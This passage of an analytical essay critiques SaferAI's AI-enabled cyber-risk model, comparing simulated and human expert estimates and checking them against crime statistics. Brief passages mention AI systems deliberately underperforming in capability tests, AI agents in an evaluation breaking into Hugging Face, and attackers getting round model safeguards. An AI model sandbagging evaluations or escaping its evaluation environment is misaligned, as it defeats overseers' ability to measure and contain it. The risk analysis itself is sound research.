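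A repeat of the ransomware study also found close agreement on probabilities and weaker agreement on quantities, but the differences did not all go in the direction SaferAI had found. For the more capable AI systems, Opus 4.1's estimates of the increase in gangs and attempts were higher than the median human expert's, while GPT-5.1's were closer to the human figures. The two comparisons are not exactly alike, because Lorenz and Fritz used medians, which very high human estimates barely affect. Still, the lower estimates from SaferAI's simulated experts may be specific to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and another model might have given higher losses in all eight scenarios.

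The choice of model affected the answers more than the choice of persona did. In the first round, answers differed by an average of 2.4 points per question between personas on the same model, and by 4.8 points between models given the same persona. After the simulated experts read a summary of one another's arguments, the difference between personas fell to 0.5 points, while the difference between models was still 4.4. Replacing the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters" changed the answers to the pilot's questions by only 2 or 3 points. SaferAI's five personas are therefore closer to one expert asked five times than to five experts. A panel of five different models would probably be more varied, although models trained on similar text may share errors.

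Lorenz and Fritz also found an ambiguous question in SaferAI's study. The experts were given a 30% chance that the victim pays and an average payment of $550,000, and had to estimate the ransom when attackers use AI. Four of the five simulated experts on each model started from $165,000, the average across all victims, including those who don't pay, so their estimates came out below the baseline. After Lorenz and Fritz specified that the ransom meant the amount a paying victim hands over, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6% of the median human estimate at every level of AI ability. Opus 4.1's estimates were close to the human median at the lowest level but rose to 1.7 times that median at the top level.

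Finding and correcting this ambiguity took little effort with simulated experts, whereas SaferAI would have had to reconvene nine busy people. Testing questions before human experts answer them may be the best present use for simulated experts. There are probably other ambiguities, since a commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* who identifies as one of SaferAI's modellers says that experts often interpret even very narrow questions differently.

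Researchers have also tested simulated experts in fields with better data. In *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Hansen, Kazinnik and colleagues (2025) gave language models the characteristics of real economic forecasters and the economic data available at the time. The models' forecasts were similar to the human ones and often more accurate, particularly over longer periods. Such forecasts can be checked against government figures for growth and inflation, but there is no official count of ransomware gangs to check an estimate of their number against.

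Climate science is a closer parallel. Lorenz and Fritz used two language models to repeat a 2019 study in which specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. For 2050 under strong warming, the models' median was about 65 millimetres and the specialists' median was 120. For 2300, the two models' estimates differed by a factor of 2.6. As with ransomware, the estimates diverged more as the questions moved further from anything people had observed.

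### More experts, or better ones

With only nine people, the average depends heavily on who took part. Suppose eight experts expect losses of $100 million a year and one expects $2 billion. The average is $311 million, about three times what the other eight expect, and it would fall to $100 million if the ninth had not taken part. The median is $100 million either way, but it gives no weight to the possibility that the ninth expert is right. The expected loss depends on how likely that is, and if the chance is one in nine, it is $311 million.

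A larger panel makes the result depend less on any one person. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached several specified abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, calls this the largest study of expert views on AI and bioweapons. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study with 272 experts on broader questions, such as which AI risks are the most severe.

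If experts' errors are independent, averaging the estimates of 46 experts gives less than half the random error of averaging nine. SaferAI could probably recruit more experts by asking each one fewer questions. Forty-five experts who each answered 10 questions would supply as many estimates as nine who each answered 50. But in each simulation run, SaferAI takes all the factors from one expert to keep that person's views together, and it couldn't do that if each expert had covered only a fifth of the model. A larger panel also wouldn't reduce errors that all the experts share.

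The other remedy is to find out which experts deserve more weight. SaferAI currently weights them all equally. The usual method, set out by the statistician Roger Cooke in 1991, adds calibration questions whose answers the experts don't know but the researchers do, or soon will. For each question, experts give a low value that they think has a 5% chance of being too high, a median, and a high value that they think has a 5% chance of being too low. Over 20 questions, the true answer should fall below a well-calibrated expert's 90% range about once and above it about once.

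Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. To calculate it, let p be the expected shares of true answers in the four intervals that the three values mark out (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%), and s the shares that actually fall there. The mismatch over n questions is

2n × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

and the score is the chance that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds it. For 20 questions, with the misses split evenly between the two sides and the other answers split evenly around the middle value, the scores are:

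| True answers outside the 90% range | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 1 |
| 4 of 20 | 0.62 |
| 8 of 20 | 0.006 |
| 12 of 20 | about 0.000001 |

The expert's weight is this score multiplied by a measure of how narrow the ranges are, so nobody can earn a high weight by giving enormous ranges for every question. The method penalizes poor calibration so heavily that someone whose ranges miss 8 times out of 20 has almost no influence if anyone else on the panel is well calibrated. One or two members of a panel of nine can easily end up with nearly all the weight. In the example above, the expected loss would be $100 million if the ninth expert got no weight and $1.05 billion if that expert got half the weight.

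Weighting does not always change the answer much. In the ice-sheet study, Lorenz and Fritz found that the performance-weighted median for 2050 under strong warming was close to the equally weighted median. Weighting would matter more for ransomware if the few people with very high estimates were much better or much worse calibrated than the rest.

SaferAI could test its experts' calibration by asking what share of ransomware victims will pay next quarter, how much gangs will receive in total according to blockchain analysts, or how the next AI system will score on CyberGym. The same questions would work for language models, provided the answers appear after their training ends. The results would show which experts are overconfident, and might explain some of the disagreement about quantities. But an expert may predict next quarter's ransom payments well and still be unable to estimate how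 many gangs would form if AI could solve a given benchmark task. No calibration question can test that directly until criminals have had such an AI for some time.

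## Whether multiplying the factors gives the harm

For any past year, the four-factor formula is true by definition, because the number of attacks, times the share that succeeded, times the average loss per success, is the total loss. But a forecaster has to estimate the factors separately before anyone knows the total. Reasonable estimates can give a bad total, mostly because the factors influence one another and a few attacks can do most of the damage.

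### Skilled attackers pass more than one stage

Attackers differ in skill and victims differ in security, so an attacker who gets through one stage is more likely than average to get through the next. Suppose an attack has five stages. Half of the attackers succeed at each stage with a probability of 0.9, and the other half with a probability of 0.3. The average at every stage is 0.6, and multiplying that average five times gives

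0.6⁵ = 7.8%

Suppose an attack has five steps, and half of attackers are skilled enough to complete each step 90% of the time, while the other half complete each step 30% of the time. The skilled half complete the whole attack 59% of the time (0.9⁵) and the unskilled half 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵), so the overall success rate is 29.6%. That is nearly four times the 7.8% obtained by multiplying the average success rate for each step (0.6⁵).

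Multiplication gives the right answer if each estimate covers only the attackers who have passed all the earlier stages. Most of the unskilled attackers drop out early, so the success rate rises:

| Stage | Skilled share of those still in | Success rate at this stage | Share of all attacks remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 45% |
| 3 | 90% | 84% | 38% |
| 4 | 96% | 88% | 33% |
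| 5 | 99% | 89% | 29.6% |

SaferAI asks experts to assume success only at the previous stage, which is enough if every stage is necessary and the order is fixed. Murray and colleagues justify this by noting that failure at any tactic makes the whole attack fail, but that shows only that every tactic is necessary, not that the order is fixed. All five stages in the example are necessary too, but if attackers can attempt them in any order, passing stage 4 doesn't imply having passed stages 1 to 3. Every estimate after the first would then be 75%, and the total would be 0.6 × 0.75⁴ = 19%, still well short of 29.6%.

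Real attacks can have this problem because SaferAI's list of tactics may not follow the order in which attackers use them. The small-business ransomware model puts discovery after privilege escalation, but an intruder can look around a network before gaining administrator rights. When an expert estimates the chance that an intruder who has finished discovery will spread to other computers, the estimate may include intruders who never gained those rights.

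The wording of the questions may add to the error. In the prompt template published with their methodology, Murray and colleagues tell the simulated experts that success will vary with the attacker's skill and the target's defences, and ask for the mean across all attempts. Taken literally, that mean is the 60% in the example. The template also has a space for assumptions about each stage, where SaferAI may have added that the earlier stages had succeeded. If SaferAI didn't add this, the models probably understate how often attacks succeed.

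Comparing the result with a baseline calculated the same way does not remove the error. Suppose AI raises the unskilled attackers' success rate from 0.3 to 0.5 at every stage and does nothing for the skilled ones. The overall success rate rises from 29.6% to 31.1%, a relative increase of only 5%, because even with AI the unskilled attackers complete just 3% of their attacks. But the average success rate at each stage rises from 0.6 to 0.7, and multiplying those averages gives an overall rate 2.2 times as high as before. A model that multiplies averages can therefore put the success rate much too low and the uplift much too high.

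SaferAI answers that all the stages depend on the AI's benchmark level, which accounts for some of the connection between them. This covers only the part that comes from the AI. In the example, the gap between 7.8% and 29.6% would remain even if every attacker used the same AI system.

The methodology paper describes a better remedy, a "common parent", which is an extra variable, such as the attacker's skill, that affects several stages at once. The modeller would calculate the 59% and the 0.2% separately and average them only at the end. Murray and colleagues left this out of the cyber models for simplicity. Separate estimates for skilled and unskilled gangs in the small-business ransomware model would raise each expert's workload from 50 sets of estimates to 75, and somebody would also have to estimate how many gangs are skilled. The extra work seems worthwhile for at least one scenario,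 to find out how large the error is.

### Stages that attackers repeat

A single success rate also hides how an attacker succeeds. Suppose that each time an intruder tries to move to another computer, there is a 30% chance that it works, a 20% chance that the company notices and throws the intruder out, and a 50% chance that nothing happens and the intruder tries again. The chance of eventually succeeding is

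0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 60%

If AI raises the chance of success per try to 40% by reducing the share of tries where nothing happens, the total chance of success rises to 67%. If AI instead halves the chance of being noticed, the total rises to 75%. An expert who has to give one figure for the whole stage must do this calculation mentally, probably without knowing how many tries to allow for.

Calculations of this kind are called Markov models. Touzet and colleagues mention combining them with other methods to calculate risk that builds up over several dependent steps. Murray and colleagues considered them but rejected them because they need many probabilities that nobody has observed. This objection is fair for modelling a whole attack, but weaker for modelling one stage that attackers repeat many times.

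One cause can also affect all nine scenarios at once. If testers fail to bring out an AI system's full ability, or the system deliberately does badly in tests, every estimate based on its score will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that in a more complete model this possibility would outweigh every other source of uncertainty. Adding more scenarios would not help, because they would have the same error.

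### Attackers and defenders who react

One commenter objected that SaferAI's formula leaves out how attackers and companies respond to successful attacks, and would rather ask experts for the total damage. If an attack becomes very profitable, many more criminals will try it. If companies lose too much money, they will improve their defences, and the easiest victims will already have been hit. The commenter thought these omissions could change the result far more than any error in the individual estimates.

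The invented example of 200 ransomware groups, each making 10 attempts a year and causing $1 million in damage per success, shows how much the total can move:

| What happens | Groups | Success rate | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 200 | 10% | $200 million |
| AI doubles the success rate | 200 | 20% | $400 million |
| The profits attract 50% more groups | 300 | 20% | $600 million |
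| New defences halve the success rate | 300 | 10% | $300 million |

All four totals come from the same formula. A forecaster who considers only what the AI can do would predict $400 million, which is too low while new groups are arriving and too high once companies have reacted. The order also matters, because losses never reach $600 million if companies react before the new groups arrive.

SaferAI's experts can allow for some of this. Under the methodology, they consider whether AI would entice less skilled people into crime, and an expert who expects 300 groups can answer 300. But the incentive depends on the overall success rate, which nobody knows until the modeller has combined the estimates for all the stages. The modeller could easily improve this by showing the experts the calculated success rate and the gangs' implied income, then asking them about the number of groups again.

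Murray and colleagues acknowledge that better attacks might attract more attackers and that their models do not measure this connection. One of the modellers also agreed with the commenter that the models' biggest drawback is probably that they are static, but was not confident that experts estimating the total directly would handle this any better.

### Success and the number of attempts

More successful attacks do not always mean more attempts. One of SaferAI's estimates of the number of attempts assumes that a gang needs 12 paid ransoms a year, that 10% of attempts succeed and that 30% of victims pay:

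12 / (0.1 × 0.3) = 400 attempts

If AI doubled the success rate, the gang could make the same money with half as many attempts, or 200. If it only wanted a steady income, it would cut back to that number and the damage would hardly change, but if it wanted as much money as possible, it would attack more, since each attempt would earn more on average. Real gangs are probably somewhere in between, so the modeller has to decide how much the number of attempts changes when the success rate rises.

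The same calculation shows a small inconsistency in the baseline. SaferAI eventually calculated a success rate of 6.4%, not 10%. At 6.4%, a gang would need 625 attempts for its 12 ransoms, and SaferAI's other estimate based on past successes would rise from 350 to about 550. Both exceed 500, the top of SaferAI's range for attempts. SaferAI relied mostly on how many attacks ten people could manage, which does not depend on the success rate, so its choice of 200 may still be reasonable. But the historical evidence is about the number of successes, so a modeller who takes it seriously should lower either attempts or the success rate when the other is higher than expected, rather than let the two vary independently.

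SaferAI's modellers usually mention a copula as the remedy for linked factors. Touzet and colleagues describe it as a function that separates each factor's own range of values from how the factors move together. Experts would give the same ranges as before and also estimate how strongly, for example, the number of gangs correlates with the success rate.

A simple case shows what this can do to the average. If two factors X and Y both have lognormal distributions (their logarithms follow a bell curve) and a standard copula links them, then

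mean of XY = mean of X × mean of Y × e^(ρσ₁σ₂)

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two logarithms and ρ is the correlation between them. With both standard deviations at 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the average loss is 65% higher than the product of the two averages. With a correlation of −0.5, it is 39% lower.

One of the modellers said that SaferAI had not used copulas because experts would have to estimate the extra parameters, and bad estimates might do more harm than leaving those parameters out. A deeper limitation is that copulas describe how things vary together but not what causes what. A government that wants to know how paying for better defences would change the number of gangs needs to know the cause, so a common parent variable or an explicit model of profits would be more useful.

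### How much AI helps defenders

Recent history gives some idea of how quickly both sides can react. Police disrupted the ransomware operation LockBit in February 2024, which seems to have damaged it badly. Its affiliates' average ransom fell from about $30,000 in 2024 to about $5,000 in 2025, according to figures Murray and colleagues collected. But other criminals set up new operations, and the number of ransomware groups that publicly list victims rose from 43 to 68 after the takedown.

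The same AI tools that help attackers can help defenders find flaws in their own software before attackers do, according to ABA Banking Journal's *BIS* (2026), a report on a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements. The bank still thinks the costs may favour attackers. It puts the cost of launching an attack with AI at $50 to $10,000, depending on the model, and expects defenders to spend more on computing because they will have to detect more frequent attacks.

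Its main argument is that an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to protect everything. Suppose a company has 20 internet-facing systems, each with a 5% chance of having an exploitable flaw. The chance that at least one system has such a flaw is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the company uses AI to fix half of the flaws, the chance for each system falls to 2.5%, but the chance that at least one has a flaw falls only to 40%.

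This is an economic argument, with no measurement of how many attacks AI has stopped. It is also mainly about breaking in. Once an attacker is inside, the defender may need to notice only one of the attacker's many mistakes. The bank's reasoning supports SaferAI's decision to concentrate on attackers for a forecast of about a year. The bank goes slightly further than SaferAI did, since it expects attackers to gain even if both sides adopt AI at the same speed. But its reasoning doesn't justify holding defences constant. SaferAI says its models could include better defences, and plans to consider them in future work.

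The objection that attackers will run out of easy victims looks weaker, at least for small-business ransomware. SaferAI's baseline has only about 2,000 attempts a year, while the world has tens of millions of small and medium-sized companies. Many are smaller than those in the scenario, but about 10% of vulnerable devices may remain unpatched four months after a patch becomes available. Ten gangs could hardly exhaust that supply, though they might if AI made patching much faster.

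### Rare, very large losses

Most cyberattacks cost their victims fairly little, and a few cost an enormous amount. A lognormal distribution is a common way to describe losses like this. If the logarithm of the loss has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

median loss = e^μ

mean loss = e^(μ + σ²/2)

For a lognormal distribution with σ = 2, the mean is e² ≈ 7.4 times the median. If half of all attacks cost less than $100,000, the average attack costs about $739,000.

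An expert could easily underestimate the average cost of an attack. In this distribution, 84% of attacks cost less than the average, and the most expensive 1% account for 37% of the damage. Someone who has investigated 20 incidents has an 82% chance of never having seen one from that top 1%. If asked what an attack costs, they would probably give the cost of a typical one, around $100,000. Multiplying this figure by the number of successful attacks would give about a seventh of the true expected loss. Using the most likely single value, which is under $2,000, would underestimate the loss even more.

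SaferAI asks experts for the average loss per attack, which should include rare disasters. But Murray and colleagues doubt that experts account for these, and conclude in their methodology paper that the models probably underestimate total harm where losses are very uneven. The PERT curves they fit to the damage estimates also have a fixed upper limit, so the simulation never draws a loss above it.

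The size of this error depends on the scenario. There is a limit to how much a company with revenue of $10 million to $50 million can lose, and SaferAI's baseline for ransoms is already an average that includes the large ones. The error is likely to be much bigger for attacks on electricity companies, where the damage could spread to millions of customers. SaferAI has only simulated estimates for these attacks.

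Murray and colleagues recommend modelling the extreme losses separately. With the distribution above and 100 successful attacks a year, for example, the results would be:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Expected annual loss, using the mean | $74 million |
| Expected annual loss, wrongly using the median | $10 million |
| Chance of at least one loss above $10 million in a year | 66% |
| Chance of at least one loss above $100 million in a year | 2.7% |

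The last two rows assume that the attacks are independent, which may not be true if many victims use the same software. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance each year of losing $1 million. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If the attacks are independent, about ten companies lose money in a typical year. If every attack depends on one flaw in software they all use, nobody loses anything in 99 years out of 100, and in the other year all 1,000 companies lose money, $1 billion in total. Multiplying the factors gives the correct average in both cases, but an insurer would need far more money in reserve for the second.

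### Attacks that partly succeed or change course

SaferAI's models treat each tactic as a success or a failure, and a single failure sets the damage to zero. In the small-business ransomware baseline, about 80 of every 1,000 attempts steal the company's files, and 64 of those also encrypt its data. The other 16 count as failures, although the gang has the files and can threaten to publish them.

Some real gangs prefer to steal data without encrypting it. Murray and colleagues note that Cl0p, once known for doing both, now increasingly only steals data. A cybersecurity expert who reviewed one of SaferAI's baseline models said that a gang often has enough for extortion if it gets about 60% of the data it wanted.

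If stealing the files did half as much damage as a full attack, counting those 16 attempts would raise the expected loss by an eighth. That increase is small compared with the other uncertainties in the model. But leaving them out could affect the estimated uplift more, because AI that is good at finding and copying files would turn harmless failures into partial successes that the model ignores. Partial failures can matter too, since an attacker who leaves traces while getting in may carry on but is more likely to be caught later. Murray and colleagues want future models to include these in-between outcomes.

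The models also leave out tactics that help an attacker but aren't essential, such as persistence, which one security company found in 82% of the ransomware attacks it observed in 2022. SaferAI thinks gangs work too fast to need persistence, and another company's data supports this, with an average of around 17 hours from break-in to ransom demand. Leaving it out is reasonable for attacks on small companies, but the model would have no separate stage for an AI tool that made it easier to stay hidden for weeks.

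Attackers can also change their route. SaferAI generally avoids steps where different outcomes lead to different kinds of attack, because each branch needs its own estimates. Its methodology does allow for several independent routes, which it combines with the same OR rule as techniques. When routes share later stages, Murray and colleagues advise calculating those stages only once. Suppose a gang can get in through a software flaw with a probability of 0.6 or by phishing with a probability of 0.3, and has a 10% chance of completing the attack from there. The chance of getting in by at least one route is 1 − (0.4 × 0.7) = 72%, so the attack succeeds 7.2% of the time. Treating the two routes as separate attacks would give 1 − (0.94 × 0.97) = 8.8%, because it gives the gang a second chance at the shared stages.

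A model that included only the software flaw would have given an answer of 6%. Experts may already allow for some alternatives, since SaferAI points out in its notes on the execution stage that attackers can switch techniques when one fails. It is harder to tell whether the experts also allow for a gang that gives up on the flaw and sends a phishing email instead.

### Criminals who sell to other criminals

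When an initial access broker sells stolen passwords, the victim has suffered little harm beyond the cost of removing the password-stealing software. The serious damage comes when a buyer uses the passwords, perhaps months later.

SaferAI modelled the broker's work in detail, including the number of phishing campaigns each broker runs and the number of emails in each, but used rougher assumptions for how often buyers use the passwords successfully and what those attacks cost. It therefore did the least work on the part of the model that determines most of the harm. The model also assumes that buyers use the passwords for ransomware, when they could use them for spying or fraud.

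Murray and colleagues suggest using the output of the broker model as an input to a ransomware model. This would show how AI help for brokers leads to more ransomware. The modeller would have to avoid counting losses twice, because damage from an attack with stolen passwords could appear under both the broker and the gang that bought them.

### Limited access to the AI

SaferAI assumes that every attacker has unrestricted access to the AI, because reports show that people can still get around the safeguards of the most advanced systems. The correction it suggests for the future, multiplying the added loss by the probability of full access, is too generous to safeguards if attackers have something else to use. Suppose unrestricted access to the best system would add $100 million a year to losses, and a freely downloadable system would add $60 million. If 20% of attackers get full access to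 the best system and the rest use the free one, the added loss is

(0.2 × $100 million) + (0.8 × $60 million) = $68 million

Multiplying $100 million by 20% would give only $20 million, which implies that the safeguards prevent $80 million in losses. They prevent $32 million. Access probably also depends on skill, since an intelligence service can get around safeguards that would stop an amateur. A single probability of access for all attackers would then understate the effect of safeguards in the phishing scenario and overstate it in espionage.

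### New attacks, and attacks with no attacker

Multiplying the factors doesn't count losses from kinds of attack that the model leaves out. Murray and colleagues say that completely new attacks would require a different approach from theirs. The missing losses could be small in a one-year forecast but grow over time, as AI makes possible attacks for which there is no past data.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No criminal gang or intelligence service was using the agents. All five levels of SaferAI's attacker scale describe operations by people, so its formula would start with zero attackers and give a loss of zero, however capable the agents were.

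A modeller could start from the number of times developers run such agents instead:

Expected annual loss = runs per year × chance that a run gets out of control × chance that it then does damage × average damage

In an invented example with 10,000 runs a year, a 1 in 1,000 chance per run of losing control, a 1 in 10 chance of damage after that and an average loss of $5 million, the expected annual loss would be $5 million. The runs would be far from independent, because many of them use the same AI system behind the same barriers. If one agent finds a way out, hundreds may follow, so the average would again be a poor guide to the worst year.

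Murray and colleagues believe that their method can be extended to AI systems that escape human control, although there is no baseline without AI to compare the result with. The result would have to be in dollars or some other unit of harm, because a ratio such as "three times the baseline" would be meaningless. One of the modellers has since said that SaferAI is taking a very different, more qualitative approach to this kind of risk.

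## Whether recorded attacks and losses bear the estimates out

If SaferAI's estimates are roughly right, the effects they predict should be starting to show in records of real crime. The small-business ransomware model shows most clearly what to look for. With the AI of late 2025, the simulated experts' best guesses are 12 gangs making 215 attempts each, instead of 10 making 200, so attempts rise by 29%. Multiplying their best guesses for the stages of the attack gives a success rate about 1.6 times as high. Together, these changes would roughly double the number of successful attacks, and each would cost about 12% more. Murray and colleagues warn against multiplying best guesses like this, so the figures are only a rough guide.

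The estimates also assume that every gang makes full use of AI. If only a fraction *a* of gangs do, and those gangs double their successful attacks, the total is multiplied by 1 + *a*. A recorded rise of 14% would fit the model if 14% of gangs used AI fully, and a rise of 60% would fit if 60% did. Testing the model therefore also requires evidence about how many attackers use AI and what they use it for.

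### How attackers used Claude

AI companies can see some malicious use in their own users' activity. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers summarised each account's activity and matched it to ATT&CK, which gave 13,873 observations. Of these accounts, 67.3% used Claude to write malware, and 84.4% used it for some form of defense evasion, such as disguising code. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement.

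SaferAI's small-business ransomware model has no separate estimate of how much AI helps with either of the two common uses. Lateral movement, one of the tactics where SaferAI estimated the most uplift, was among the rarest uses. This doesn't show that the estimates are wrong. Faster malware writing can lead to more attempts, and in SaferAI's baseline most attempts fail before lateral movement. But the experts were often estimating the effect of uses that were still uncommon.

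Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. For detection alone to explain the rise, Anthropic would have had to become about 2.5 times better at catching the riskier accounts relative to the low-risk ones, which would be a big change in six months but is possible.

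The techniques changed in the same direction. Account discovery rose 8.9%, while phishing fell 8.6%. Account discovery usually means listing the accounts on a network the attacker has already entered, so attackers may well have been using AI later in their attacks, but better detection of AI use at that stage would produce the same pattern.

The 832 accounts also include only attackers whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in enough detail. They leave out criminals who run a downloadable AI system on a private computer, and probably also those who ask Claude for a few harmless-looking scripts. Phishers have an especially easy alternative, since many AI systems can write a good email. The percentages describe detected misuse of one company's product, so they don't provide the missing fraction *a*.

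### Why use is not the same as uplift

An attacker who writes malware with AI might otherwise have found similar malware elsewhere. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study by the American telecoms company Verizon, compared AI-assisted malware with known malware. In the median case, 55 known examples did the same thing. Less than 2.5% of the observations involved techniques with one known example or none.

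AI could still have saved these attackers time, or helped people who wouldn't have known how to use the existing code. Measuring that would require knowing what the same people would have achieved without AI, which account records can't show.

The accounts also don't show how often attacks worked. Guru and colleagues calculate their risk score from the attacker's threat profile, Claude's contribution and the actual or potential impact. They add the points for each instead of multiplying them so that someone who builds working malware but has no known victim still counts as a concern. In SaferAI's formula, an attacker with no victims causes no loss. The rise from 33% to 56% may justify watching these accounts more closely, but a modeller can't enter it as a higher success rate.

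### Attacks that look ordinary in ATT&CK

The 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic investigated received the maximum risk score of 100. The attackers used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, and dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many. The campaign stood out because the attackers had built software around Claude Code that let the AI carry out successive stages and decide what to do next. ATT&CK had entries for the individual techniques but none for this orchestration.

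A model that estimates each tactic separately can have the same gap. An AI agent that completes five stages without supervision may be no more likely than a person to succeed at each one, but a single attacker can run many such agents at once. SaferAI's formula can account for this through its factor for the number of attempts per attacker. Its simulated experts raised that factor by only 7.5% for late-2025 AI, which may be too little if such agents become common.

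Attackers' skill was also a poor predictor of how they used AI. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The correlation between skill and the rest of the risk score was only 0.28. SaferAI assigns each scenario to attackers at one level of capability, which becomes harder to justify if AI lets amateurs do work that used to require an expert.

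### Whether attacks became more frequent

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts complaints that victims chose to make to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The table's 2024 total comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* (2026).

| Type of complaint | 2024 | 2025 | Change in complaints | Change in losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
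| All | 859,532 | 1,008,597 | +17% | +26% |
| Investment fraud | 47,919 | 72,984 | +52% | +32% |
| Business email compromise | 21,442 | 24,768 | +16% | +10% |
| Data breach | 3,204 | 3,963 | +24% | +19% |
| Ransomware | 3,156 | 3,611 | +14% | +159% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 193,407 | 191,561 | −1% | +208% |

Complaints about business email compromise rose slightly more slowly than complaints overall, and their average loss per complaint fell by 5%, to about $123,000. One might have expected these complaints to rise unusually fast, because SaferAI estimated the largest uplift for its phishing scenario, which is a kind of business email compromise.

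Losses from phishing and spoofing tripled while complaints hardly changed. More convincing messages could have caused this, but so could a few large cases or a change in how victims describe what happened. Phishing complaints from people aged 60 and over more than doubled in a year when the total fell, so the age mix of people complaining was also changing.

The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, uses a representative sample of businesses rather than complaints. Of these businesses, 43% had noticed a breach or attack in the past year, the same share as in the previous survey. Phishing affected 38%, down from 42% two years earlier, and ransomware affected 1%, down from 3%.

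People interviewed for the survey thought phishing had become easier to commit and more frequent. The 38% figure can't show whether they were right, because a business that received one phishing email counts the same as one that received a thousand. The survey also covers only attacks that businesses noticed, so if AI makes phishing harder to recognise, the recorded share could fall as the attacks improve. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025) attributed an earlier fall, from 50% to 43%, mainly to fewer small firms identifying phishing. Those firms may have received less phishing or failed to notice it.

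The ransomware figures are also hard to interpret, because two surveys show different trends for the same two years. Tech Monitor (2025) reported from the previous survey that the share of businesses affected had risen from less than 0.5% to 1%, while the new survey gives 3% for both years. The lower figures probably include only incidents that met the legal definition of a crime.

Verizon found ransomware in 48% of the breaches it analysed, up from 44% in the previous edition. The number of breaches analysed also rose, from 12,195 (ASIS International, 2025) to more than 22,000, so the number involving ransomware went from about 5,400 to more than 10,500. That is close to the doubling that SaferAI's best guesses imply, but it doesn't confirm them, because Verizon had added new contributors and begun collecting much more data on ransomware gangs' activity. Those changes would have raised the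 count even if crime had stayed the same.

### Whether attacks became more expensive

SaferAI's simulated experts estimated that the AI of late 2025 would raise the share of ransomware victims who pay from 30% to 34%, and the average ransom by 14%. In Verizon's data, 31% of victims paid, continuing a decline, and the median ransom fell 7%, from $150,000 to $139,875.

The fall in the median ransom in Verizon's data is evidence against the simulated experts' estimates, and it fits the view of the human experts who doubted that hacking ability would help with negotiation. The evidence isn't strong, because the victims in Verizon's data include organisations of every size, and a few huge payments could raise the average ransom while the median falls. Victims may also have had better backups or stricter policies against paying, which would hide an increase caused by AI.

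The FBI's figures are even less useful for estimating damage. The FBI recorded ransomware losses of $60 million in 2023, $12 million in 2024 and $32 million in 2025. The 2025 figure is about $9,000 per complaint, whereas SaferAI's baseline is $815,000 per successful attack. The FBI says its total normally leaves out lost business, wages, equipment and the cost of hiring outside help, and that some victims report no loss. Most of the damage that SaferAI's model estimates falls into the categories the FBI leaves out.

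DSIT's survey covers costs, but the median cost of a business's most disruptive incident was £0, and the 95th percentile was only £4,000. DSIT acknowledges that expensive incidents are too rare and varied for a survey of this size to measure well. Insurance claims could help, because insurers record what they pay towards recovery. But only 47% of British businesses reported having any insurance against cyber risks, and total claims can rise simply because more companies buy cover.

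### What people attribute to AI

In 2025, the FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of all reported losses. Investment fraud, which isn't among SaferAI's nine scenarios, accounted for 71% of the $893 million. Only 135 of the complaints were about business email compromise, with losses of $30 million, and 16 were about ransomware, with no recorded losses.

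These numbers mostly reflect what victims can see. Someone who receives a call in a cloned voice may realise that AI was involved, but a company whose files are encrypted can't tell how the gang wrote its code. The FBI notes that AI-related fraud accounted for $632 million of the more than $8 billion lost to investment fraud, and concludes that many victims don't realise how much AI the scammers used. The gap could also mean that most scammers didn't use AI.

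The FBI did not record AI as a category in 2023 or 2024, so it has no trend to report yet. Even if all $893 million in AI-related losses had been new in 2025, they would explain only about a fifth of that year's $4.3 billion rise in total losses.

The share of breaches that began with attackers exploiting a software flaw rose from 20% to 31%, and Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) says attackers are using AI to exploit known flaws within hours instead of months. The headline of Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) credits AI with helping in every breach in that 31%, which Verizon did not claim.

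In SaferAI's model, ransomware gangs get in through software flaws, so this is the kind of change it would predict. But Verizon's data suggest another cause. The median organisation had 16 known exploited flaws to patch, up from 11, and the median time to patch one fully rose from 32 days to 43, so attackers would have had more opportunities even without AI.

A share of breaches also doesn't measure how often attacks succeed. The share that came through software flaws could have risen to 31% if those breaches increased by 80% and the rest stayed constant, or if those breaches stayed constant and the rest fell by 44%. Verizon's data can't distinguish between these cases, because its collection changed so much between the two years.

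All of these crime records also end in 2025, before Claude Mythos Preview saturated Cybench. Verizon's records cover breaches up to 31 October 2025. SaferAI's lower level of AI capability dates from that same month, so most of the attacks took place when attackers had weaker systems than that.

### How to separate AI from other causes

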